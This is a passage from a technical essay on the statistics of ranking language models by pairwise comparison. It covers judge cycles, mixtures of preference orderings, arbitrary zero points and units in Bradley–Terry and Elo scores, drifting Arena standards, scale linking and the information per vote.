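|---|---|---|
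| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate is close to the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce. On more than 96 percent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers, so position bias and noise probably explain most of its cycles. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer cycles. They were most common when the three models being compared were similar, as one would also expect from noise.

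In some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's hidden criteria can produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, when answers are similar in quality. This is plausible, and Tversky's participants did something comparable, but we can't tell from the verdicts alone which criteria the judge used.

Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties made both problems worse.

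Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging over all instructions, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. When they used each model as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank across all the rankings. On average, 61 percent kept their rank between any two rankings. These figures count a move of one place the same as a large jump, so sampling noise between nearly equal models accounts for some of the changes. Failures of strong transitivity can explain the rest without any cycle.

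In an even milder example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their contests evenly, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues call this a subtle violation of transitivity because Bradley–Terry predicts 68 percent for the last pairing. But 72 percent satisfies even strong transitivity, which requires a figure of at least 68. The example shows an error in Bradley–Terry's prediction but doesn't cast doubt on the order of the models.

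### Several orderings within one model

Cycles mean something different when the respondent is a language model, because researchers then want to measure the ordering itself. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted language models' choices with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that each option has a single typical utility for the respondent. Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model is more like a parliament, with several consistent orderings that determine its choices at different times.

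Seven open-weight models completed four tasks, each with 50 options. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life (the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays). Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in a task several times, in four wordings and both orders.

Chawla and colleagues first measured how far the win rates fell short of strong transitivity. They compared this shortfall with the one in simulated choices, where the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two options' average win rates. The real shortfall was larger in nearly all cases, and it stayed larger when they analysed each wording and order separately. A single scale with independent, equal errors therefore doesn't describe the choices well. But W, X, Y and Z fail the same test even though they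 have only one ordering, so the result doesn't show that a model has several orderings.

Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings by fitting a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and share of purely random choices. They left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the left-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the self-driving-car dilemmas and the half-lives.

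They also calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. The number bears little relation to the violations of strong transitivity:

| Model and task | Shortfall from strong transitivity beyond the simulation | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, dilemmas | 0.026 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.0 |
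| Qwen 2.5 14B, half-lives | 0.055 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.0 |

Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 violate strong transitivity more than the model above them in the table, yet the mixture analysis finds only one ordering in each, so something other than multiple orderings must cause at least some of their violations. Correlated errors are an obvious candidate, since the dilemmas include people who share an age, sex or profession. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate correlated errors from multiple orderings. The highest counts of orderings are also uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's figure for the dilemmas was 4.9.

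For human answers to the dilemmas, the analysis found one ordering that protects children and pregnant women, with 59 percent of the weight, and another that protects doctors and executives, with 26 percent. Different people plausibly hold these two views. It is less clear what an ordering represents in a language model, especially because several orderings also appear in the factual tasks. Four of the seven models had between two and 4.5 effective orderings of half-lives, and plural moral values can't be the cause because a half-life has only one correct answer.

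Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual orderings to persistent confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Denver's actual rank in the United States is 19th. The same kind of confusion could affect moral dilemmas, where there is no answer key to check against. Finding several orderings in a moral task is therefore weak evidence that a model holds several sets of values.

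### Moral choices that fit no mixture

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the mixture idea directly. They gave the language model pairs of short descriptions of acts and asked which act was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

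Wasson and colleagues paired seven principles in all 21 possible ways. They wrote out each pair at six levels of severity and presented it in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. They used the model's output probabilities for each answer instead of counting repeated answers. This removed the sampling noise that complicates human experiments, but it also required the models to answer without reasoning first.

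| Condition | All five models, 60 sets | GPT-5.2, 12 sets | DeepSeek V3.2, 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, followed at least half the time for every pair | 36 (60%) | 10 | 9 |
| One ordering, followed at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 (13%) | 6 | 0 |
| Some mixture of orderings | 13 (22%) | 5 | 5 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models' choices have only weak or unstable structure. Still, the 60 percent is far above chance. Only 0.24 percent of the roughly two million ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs agree with an ordering, so coin tosses would produce an ordering in about one set out of 400.

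The 22 percent may also include sets that fail the mixture test by very little, because exact probabilities leave no margin for error. If A beats B and B beats C 99.9 percent of the time, and A beats C 97 percent of the time, the triangle sum is 2.028 and no mixture fits, even though the ordering is very clear. The count of 13 sets doesn't separate such narrow failures from strong cycles.

The effect of presentation order is more damaging. Swapping the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to second-last. Position bias can also create a ranking by itself. If the acts in each pair always appear in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks whichever act appears first will rank them in list order, and swapping every pair will reverse the ranking.

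### An average ordering that matches no set

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the disorder largely disappeared. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture of orderings, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ordering matched none of the orderings in the separate sets.

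The mathematics explains part of this. Averaging several mixtures gives another mixture, so averaging can create a fit but never destroy one. Majorities behave less predictably, and averaging two consistent sets can produce a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example with win rates for A over B, B over C, and A over C:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
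| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | none |

An average can be informative even if it matches no single set. An exact match is a demanding test, because seven principles have 5,040 possible orderings and the acts differ between levels of severity. But a user can't predict from the average how the model will decide a particular case. The shared ordering may also reflect how bad the chosen acts were rather than the principles themselves, because human raters had judged the violations of physical care to be worse than those of loyalty at every level. The published rankings of AI models' values, which are ipsative, also average over many dilemmas and have the same weakness.

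A leaderboard, by contrast, is usually meant to average over instructions. Xu and colleagues used a judge to measure the 20 models' overall quality, so a cycle on one instruction matters little if it disappears in the average. When researchers are measuring the chooser itself, averaging can remove the inconsistency they want to know about.

### Whether the two studies can both be right

Chawla and colleagues' explanation conflicts with most of Wasson and colleagues' data. Each part of a Bradley–Terry mixture gives the options random utilities, and every draw of utilities ranks them. The model's random choices can also be treated as rankings, because tossing a coin for each pair gives the same win rates as drawing all rankings equally often. The whole model is therefore a mixture of rankings, so it must meet the triangle condition and could not exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed Wasson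 and colleagues' test.

The mixture predicts the choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model, but it may still not fit them, in which case the two results are compatible. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to choices pooled over wordings and presentation orders, and pooling can create a mixture where the separate conditions have none. They checked for violations of strong transitivity in each condition separately, but the mixture also needs to be tested that way.

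The studies also used different models and questions. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, some after reasoning, while Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of an immediate answer. Researchers could apply the triangle condition to Chawla and colleagues' choices separately for each wording and order, allowing for sampling error. Sums clearly above 2 would rule out the parliament of orderings for those choices, while sums below 2 would be consistent with it, but also with correlated errors or differences in difficulty.

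So far, there is strong evidence against the assumption that each option has a single utility, with independent, equal errors. The evidence for several orderings within a model is much weaker, and most of Wasson and colleagues' sets had a majority ordering of some kind.

### Playing every opponent

The simplest remedy for leaderboards is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and Bradley–Terry uses all the results. It doesn't remove cycles, but no single baseline can decide the ranking. Xu and colleagues measured how well each method's ranking correlated with Arena's:

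| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.632 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.684 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 0.964 | 0.863 |

Round-robin play helped in both cases, but correcting for length helped far more. The main drawback of a round robin is the number of matches, since 20 models make 190 pairings. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a shorter tournament that places a new model by matching it with opponents of similar strength, in a process similar to binary search. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this requires about five matches instead of 19 and gives almost the same ranking.

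### Discarding inconsistent comparisons

Another approach is to remove the comparisons that form cycles before calculating scores. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, tried this with 20 models on MT-Bench. They wrote four paraphrases of each question and had a judge compare all 190 pairs of models for every version. They then counted the cycles of three or four models in each version's results and, in each of eight subject categories, kept the half of the versions with the fewest cycles.

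With GPT-5 as the judge, the average distance from Arena's ranking fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse. With a smaller open judge, it fell from 0.083 to 0.070. GPT-5's distance halved for tasks that involve extracting information, from 0.099 to 0.049, but rose for the humanities, from 0.044 to 0.061. Simply ranking models by their number of wins, without any filter, achieved part of the average gain, with distances of 0.065 for GPT-5 and 0.074 for the smaller judge.

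Huang and colleagues also report that, after filtering, there are fewer signs that Bradley–Terry fits badly. This doesn't independently support the method, because filtering removes cycles, which are the main thing Bradley–Terry can't fit. The closer agreement with Arena is better evidence. It may arise because the filter favours questions on which the models clearly differ in quality, which are good for ranking.

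In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered the verdicts of a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, before using them to train a smaller model as a judge. Where the verdicts on several answers to a question formed a cycle, they ranked those answers by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking. This removed about 20 percent of the training data.

The share of answers caught in cycles then fell from 64.28 to 50.50 percent. These figures are much higher than Xu and colleagues' because they count answers in larger groups, where a few inconsistent verdicts can link many answers. Removing a random 20 percent of the data had little effect, so the drop depended on which verdicts were removed. Although the judge became much more consistent, its agreement with people rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

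Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy because a judge can be consistent by always preferring the longer answer. Filtering may also discard real disagreement. Yu and colleagues note that human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7 percent of the time on such questions. If one reader values accuracy and another values brevity, a cycle may correctly record their pooled preferences, and removing it makes the scores look more certain than the preferences are. A leaderboard that filters should publish how much it removed and from which kinds of questions, so users can see where the single ranking is least reliable.

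### Scoring each criterion separately

Asking for a separate verdict on each criterion helps tell accuracy from clarity and also removes cycles that arise from combining criteria. In the example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, the judge's ordering is consistent on each criterion, and the cycle appears only when the judge combines the criteria. Three separate Bradley–Terry scales would show that A is the most accurate answer, B the clearest and C the shortest, whereas an overall scale would give all three the same score.

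Evaluators who still want one overall ranking can add up the three scores with fixed weights. These totals can't produce a cycle, because each answer gets a single number. Cycles can occur if a judge instead picks the answer that wins on more criteria. Choosing the weights is a value judgment, and a developer of medical software would probably give accuracy more weight than a writer of advertisements would.

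When Xu and colleagues gave the judge a checklist of the criteria but still asked for one overall verdict, the number of cycles fell only slightly. Asking for a separate verdict on each criterion requires more judgments and is still open to the halo effect. It also can't fix cycles caused by noise or position bias, so evaluators should first repeat the comparisons in both orders and check which cycles remain.

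## Scores with no zero point and no fixed unit

Even with unbiased judges and no cycles, a leaderboard shows only how its models compare with each other. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and the size of a point depends on who votes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model is good enough to release, or how far models have improved since last year.

### Adding a constant to every score

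The Bradley–Terry model predicts votes from the gap between two scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves all predictions unchanged. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon's 1520 could just as well be 527 and 520. The zero point is therefore a convention. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for judge benchmarks that sets the zero point by fixing one model's score at a constant such as 1000.

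A leaderboard therefore can't show whether any of its models is good enough or safe. Suppose one leaderboard compares five medical chatbots that each give dangerous advice in one of every ten answers, and another compares five that each do so in one of every 10,000. If voters' preferences split the same way in both groups, the two leaderboards will look the same.

Reward models have the same limitation, because developers fit them to comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training teaches a reward model to score one response above another for the same prompt, but doesn't establish whether either is good. The zero point can also differ between prompts. A reward model could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from every answer about chemistry without changing any prediction about two answers to the same question. A developer who discards all answers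 below a single cut-off is therefore relying on a common zero point that the comparisons don't determine.

### Judges who notice smaller differences

The unit depends on how random the votes are. In Thurstone's law, the gap between two scores is expressed in units of the spread of the judges' errors, so judges with half the spread produce gaps twice as large. If model A beats model B 64 percent of the time, the gap is 100 Elo points. If judges with half the spread compare the same two models, the log-odds double, A wins 76 percent of the time, and the gap becomes 200 points.

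*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) allows each judge a different level of discrimination and proves that the comparisons still determine the scores only up to an arbitrary zero point and unit.

Software settings can also change the unit. The judge in JudgeArena scores each answer from 0 to 10. The program then multiplies the difference between the two scores by 0.3 and applies the logistic function to get a win probability. If one model always scored one point higher than another, it would lead by 52 Elo points. With a multiplier of 0.6, the same scores would produce a lead of 104.

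The table shows three invented models under different conventions and judges.

| | Original scores | After subtracting 1,000 | Judges twice as discriminating, B kept at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,500 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Model B | 1,200 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Model C | 1,050 | 50 | 900 |
| A's score divided by B's | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| How often A beats B | 85% | 85% | 97% |
| Gap A–B divided by gap B–C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

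The order of the models and the ratio of two gaps on the same leaderboard stay the same throughout. Several common ways of reading a leaderboard depend on quantities that don't:

- **Ratios of scores.** A model with 1,500 points isn't 25 percent better than one with 1,200, because subtracting 1,000 from both makes the ratio 2.5.
- **Equal gaps on different leaderboards.** A 50-point lead in coding and a 50-point lead in writing both mean winning about 57 percent of votes. If voters judge code more consistently than prose, the lead in coding may reflect a smaller difference in quality.
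- **Progress over time without links.** If an operator sets the average score to 1,000 every year, the average stays at 1,000 however much the models improve.

Psychometricians want a score that doesn't depend on which judges and questions the evaluator used. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this aim, called parameter invariance, to AI models. Its example is a model that drops in the ranking because a strict judge replaced a lenient one. When a judge compares two answers, the judge's leniency cancels out, so differences in discrimination are the greater threat to invariance in an arena.

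### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Arena's "both are bad" button could in principle supply the missing zero. Chen and colleagues assume that a voter presses it when neither answer reaches the quality that voter considers acceptable, so this threshold could serve as the zero point. But the threshold is not fixed, because voters pressed the button more and more often on pairs of unchanged models. The rise, against an average share of 17.1 percent, appears in all 1,260,967 votes on such pairs and also in much narrower comparisons:

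| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad", percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| The same voters over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voters on the same pairs, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy single-turn requests in English | 1.30 |
| Dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
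| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |

The share also rose among the same voters, so changes in who voted can't fully explain the increase. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. The last row helps check whether companies had quietly changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model, because such changes often affect the length of its answers. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, going from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

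Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next. This is consistent with voters' standards rising gradually as they use better AI. But the votes can't show whether people demanded more or looked more closely and noticed more faults.

Choices between answers were much more stable. The stronger model won about two thirds of the decisive votes. Its share fell in the months after May 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, but showed no trend in 2024. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 data, the 95 percent interval for the total change in its share was −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

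Someone who only wanted to choose the better of two models could therefore rely on Arena's comparisons in 2024. But the ranking didn't show that voters were rejecting both answers much more often. For a company that keeps the same model in its product for a year, that increase may matter more than the model's rank.

Relying only on "both are bad" votes would also have been misleading. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4 to 20.6 percent, because voters' standards rose as the models improved. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards kept rising at that pace.

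### The pool behind the score

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the gap between two AI models' scores wouldn't depend on which other models were in the pool. Extra opponents would only make the estimate more precise. In practice, AI models are better at some tasks than others, so their scores depend on which opponents they faced and what people asked at the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of four models and two tasks in which removing one model changed the rankings. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent of the time on the second. Most of the first 1,000 contests used the first task, and most of the next 1,000 used the second. When D was removed halfway through, B's score still reflected its early wins, but B no longer faced D when most contests used the task D was better at.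 B and C ranked higher than they did when all four models stayed, and A and D ranked lower.

The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that retiring a model can change a ranking but not how often this happens. The conditions for such a change existed on Arena. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by April 2025, although the operators' published code listed only 47 as retired. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared up to ten times as often as those from smaller developers such as Allen AI. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but anyone can check the number of inactive models against public data.

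Retiring models can also split the pool. If an old group of models never meets a new group, directly or through shared opponents, each group has its own zero point. Adding 300 points to every model in the new group would not change the prediction for any contest that took place. If the groups meet but one wins every contest between them, Bradley–Terry has no finite solution, because moving the groups further apart always improves the fit.

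Scores also depend on who votes and what they request. The French government runs an arena for conversations in French, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the arena's ranking is only indicative, because the requests, the users and their decision to take part all affect the votes.

The setting can have a large effect on ratings based on programming contests. Codeforces, a website that runs such contests, gives human contestants Elo ratings. An evaluator can place an AI model among them by finding the rating at which its expected rank equals its actual rank. Suppose about ten of 100 contestants beat a model. If all the contestants are rated 1,200, the model gets 1,582. If they are all rated 2,000, it gets 2,382. The model would get the same rating against both groups only if it placed correspondingly lower against the stronger one.

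Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested five models on contests from four divisions, which differ in their problems and contestants. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged a rating of 2,070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, the easiest. Submitting failed attempts before a correct solution, instead of after it, lowered another model's rating by as much as 394 points in one contest. Rerunning the same model changed its average by up to 349 points.

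The comparison of divisions can't separate the effect of the problems from the effect of the contestants. It also uses only two contests per division, and solving one extra problem raised DeepSeek's rating in a single contest by 1,348 points, so some of the 1,122-point difference is probably noise. Even so, a Codeforces rating means little unless the evaluator reports which contests the model entered, how many runs it had and in what order it submitted its solutions.

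### Keeping some models frozen

The simplest way to keep a scale steady is to leave some unchanged models in the pool. Chen and colleagues tested whether such models can correct for voters' rising standards. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they used only contests between other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month. They then subtracted these monthly effects from the votes in that model's own contests.

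Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average trend was 1.40 percentage points a month. The correction reduced the average trend to 0.19, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. The correction works because most of the change was common to all models. It would work less well for a change in taste that affected only some of them, such as a growing dislike of bulleted lists.

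An evaluator can align the zero points of two leaderboards with one frozen model that appears on both, but needs two to align their units. If the two models are 100 points apart on the old leaderboard and 200 on the new one, the evaluator can halve the gaps on the new one. The evaluator can then check the result with a third frozen model, whose scores should agree once the zero points and units are aligned.

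A drawback is that some votes go to models that few people still want to use. Companies can also withdraw models that run only on their own servers. Lushtaku and colleagues mention GPT-4o, which several judge benchmarks relied on before OpenAI began to retire it. Models with downloadable weights are safer. Saved answers to a fixed set of requests are safer still because they also hold the task constant, but once the requests are public, developers may train their models on them.

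### Linking sets and exam grades

Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare students who never sat the same test. Humphry and Bredemeyer (2022), in *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets*, joined a scale of 162 primary-school essays to one of 111 secondary-school essays. They took the best 82 primary essays and the weakest 32 secondary ones, so that the sets would overlap in quality, and had four experienced judges compare every pair between them. They then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and shifted the scores so that the primary essays kept their original average of zero.

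To check the link, Humphry and Bredemeyer estimated the position of each of the 32 secondary essays twice, once from comparisons with primary essays and once from comparisons with other secondary essays. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.75. They would have preferred a correlation above 0.8, but considered the relationship reasonably linear. If it had been curved, no single shift and change of unit could have joined the scales properly.

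The link required 2,624 extra comparisons. Choosing essays that overlapped made these comparisons more informative, because an essay's distance from the others is hard to estimate if it wins or loses every comparison. In a simulation with randomly chosen pairs, about a third of the comparisons between the two groups were wasted for this reason, and the estimated distance between the groups varied more than twice as much from one run to the next.

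Leaderboards that span several years need overlap too. A model 800 points ahead of an old one would win 99 percent of their contests, so 100 votes would include only about one loss. A model halfway between them would win about 91 percent against the old model and lose about 91 percent against the new one, which allows a better estimate of each step. But the errors of the steps add up. Arena votes between versions of the same model are also more decisive than their scores imply, so a chain of comparisons between only successive versions would probably exaggerate progress. Including models from other developers would reduce this risk.

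Another method needs fewer comparisons, but it works only when each piece of work already has a mark. Benton (2021), in *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales*, pairs each script from one year's exam with a script from another year's, and a judge picks the better one. A logistic regression then finds the difference in marks at which judges are equally likely to choose either script. If this happens when the second year's script has four more marks, the second exam was about four marks easier. Each script needs to appear only once, whereas reliable Bradley–Terry scores would require 10 to 14 comparisons per script.

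Examiners can use the results of a comparative judgement exercise to carry a grade boundary over from one year to the next. *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient to set qualification level grade boundaries?*, from Cambridge Assessment, reports that this takes several hundred comparisons by expert judges. The same procedure could link two versions of an AI benchmark, with judges comparing models' answers instead of exam scripts. It would only carry over an existing pass mark, so someone would first have to decide what performance deserves to pass.

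### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

Chen and colleagues recommend asking voters both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. On Arena, voters who choose "both are bad" can't also indicate which answer was less bad, and those who pick the better answer can't indicate whether the other was also good enough.

A choice model can use rejections to fix the zero point. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), people who label answers for a reward model can reject all of them, and rejection gets a score of zero. If two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, the probabilities are

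P(choose answer 1) = e^R₁ / (1 + e^R₁ + e^R₂)

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Adding a constant to both scores now changes the predictions:

| Scores of the two answers | Choose answer 1 | Choose answer 2 | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

In both rows, answer 1 gets 73 percent of the votes that choose an answer. A plain comparison couldn't distinguish the rows, but the share of rejections can.

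The paper assumes that the standard for an acceptable answer varies with the prompt, so a score of zero can mean different levels of quality on different prompts. Arena's votes show that the standard also changes over time. Asking voters whether an answer is acceptable therefore brings back the differences in leniency that comparisons cancel, and it takes more of their time. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing the current acceptance rate next to one corrected with frozen models. If people's needs have really grown, the uncorrected rate better describes their satisfaction, while the corrected rate is better for judging whether a model has changed.

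Another option is to compare every model's answers with reference answers that just meet a written standard. For example, a panel of doctors could write the least detailed answer to each medical question that they would still consider safe and complete. A model that matched this standard would win about half its comparisons with the reference answers. AlpacaEval already compares every model with a baseline, but its baseline answers come from another model and don't represent an agreed standard.

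Writing such references is expensive, and it only works for a fixed list of questions, because nobody can prepare one for every question an Arena visitor might type. A high win rate also doesn't guarantee safety. A model could beat the reference on 95 of 100 medical questions and recommend a dangerous dose on the other five. When every answer must meet a requirement, counting failures is better than any average of preferences.

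### Asking for a number in dollars

An alternative is to ask a language model what each option is worth in dollars, which have a natural zero and a familiar unit. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers were consistent with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers did not concern the models' own values.

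Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one option. Others named two options with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If a model values one room at $300 and another at $250, and both cost $200, its answer to the second type of question should be $50. Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation wouldn't look like a contradiction.

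They then looked for the set of dollar values that best fit all the average answers. Each model took nine tests, covering three descriptions of a person for each type of product. Five of the six models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four, so no model's answers as a whole fitted a single utility function. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 percent for hotel rooms.

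The contradictions were largest between the two types of question. The answers differed by more than chance could explain in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 13 percent, the two types clearly favoured different options, so a travel assistant could book a different flight or room depending on how its designer had phrased the question.

An error of a few percent may be tolerable when one flight is clearly better than another. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers, so their test doesn't show which type of question came closer to what the person would pay, or whether people would have been more consistent. But asking for dollars did not give the answers a stable unit. Anyone who asks a model for values in dollars or hours saved can run the same check by asking about each option separately and then about the difference between them.

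## How much one verdict tells: ties, repeated judgments and unequal judges

A leaderboard's scores are estimates, whatever zero and unit the operator chooses. Their precision depends on the number of votes and how much information each vote provides. A vote between evenly matched models provides the most, because its outcome is the hardest to predict. If one model nearly always wins, another win hardly changes the estimate.

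### Votes needed for a given precision

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which adds up over independent votes. If one side wins with probability p, a vote's information about the gap in log-odds is p(1 − p). After n independent votes, the standard error of the gap is

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to about 17 Elo points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 34 points either way. The number of votes needed to reach it rises steeply as contests become lopsided:

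| Win rate of the better model | Information per vote | Votes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 533 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

An arena needs far more votes to establish a small lead. For a lead of seven points, like Gemini 4 Carbon's over Gemini 4 Argon, it would need about 9,500 decisive votes between the two models. If they met only a shared opponent of similar strength, it would need four times as many votes in total, because each model's gap to that opponent would be estimated from only half the votes, and the errors of the two gaps add up.

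The formula assumes independent votes. A thousand verdicts from one judge on the same two answers measure that judge's opinion of those answers very precisely, but they are weak evidence about the models that wrote them.

### Direction without size

A vote records which answer the judge prefers but not by how much. Suppose that the judge's momentary impression of the difference varies normally around the true gap. If d is the true gap in standard deviations of this noise, a vote keeps the following share of the information in the full impression:

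φ(d)² / (Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)))

Here φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the normal distribution function. A plain choice keeps 64 percent of the information when d is 0, 44 percent when d is 1, 13 percent when d is 2, and 1.5 percent when d is 3.

Respondents can avoid much of this loss by indicating how strongly they prefer one option. In *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, Bürkner (2022) calculated how much information different response formats keep when personality statements are matched on desirability. A plain choice kept about 13 percent on average, and ranking three statements kept 39 percent. Rating the strength of preference kept 65 percent with five answer categories and 85 percent with ten.

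The 13 percent figure applies to simulated pairs that are mostly lopsided. In a typical pair, d is about 2, so a person with average traits would nearly always pick the same statement. Designers who pretest their pairs and keep the balanced ones can lose much less.

Two ratings show the size of a difference, which a single pairwise verdict leaves out. But each rating adds its own noise, and differences in severity between raters add more.

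### Accuracy for decisions about one person

An employer who wants to compare applicants needs accurate scores for each of them, including their overall level across traits. If a pair's statements have standardized loadings λ₁ and λ₂ on two traits, Bürkner shows that its information about the average of those traits is at most

(λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)

A pair with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 provides 0.06 units of information about the overall level. An opposite-keyed pair with loadings of 0.8 and −0.8 provides 3.56, as much as about 62 pairs of the first kind. The best design for accuracy alone has equal numbers of same-keyed and opposite-keyed pairs.

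Applicants can easily see through opposite-keyed pairs, so Bürkner looked for a design without them. Without them, reliability can exceed 0.8 if the test has 90 pairs with five answer categories and covers ten traits, some of them negatively correlated. The statements' loadings must also average 0.8 and differ by 0.2 within each pair.

These conditions are hard to meet. Schulte and colleagues had found an average loading of only about 0.5 in a widely used questionnaire. Bürkner also assumed that every loading was known exactly and did not test the design on people. Even with a reliability of 0.8, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way. With same-keyed pairs and few traits, scores are least accurate for people whose overall level is very high or very low, the people selection decisions most concern.

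### Forced verdicts without a preference

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. The judge prefers model A's answer in 45 pairs, prefers model B's in 25, and has no preference in the other 30. The score gap depends heavily on what happens to those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 pairs | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst drops them | 64.3% | 102 |
| The judge tosses a coin, or the analyst counts half a win for each model | 60% | 70 |
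| The judge picks the first answer, and A always comes first | 75% | 191 |
| The judge picks the first answer, and B always comes first | 45% | −35 |

If a judge has no real preference but must choose, choosing at random pulls the models' scores together and adds noise. Choosing by habit, such as picking the first or the longer answer, can reverse the order of the models, because the judge has no real preference to counteract the habit.

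*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how consistently two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same answers. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times and also rated every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a task differed from the majority verdict. Most of these deviations came from a minority of tasks. Each judge deviated in more than 20 percent of its verdicts on eight tasks, while about a third of the tasks had no deviating verdicts.

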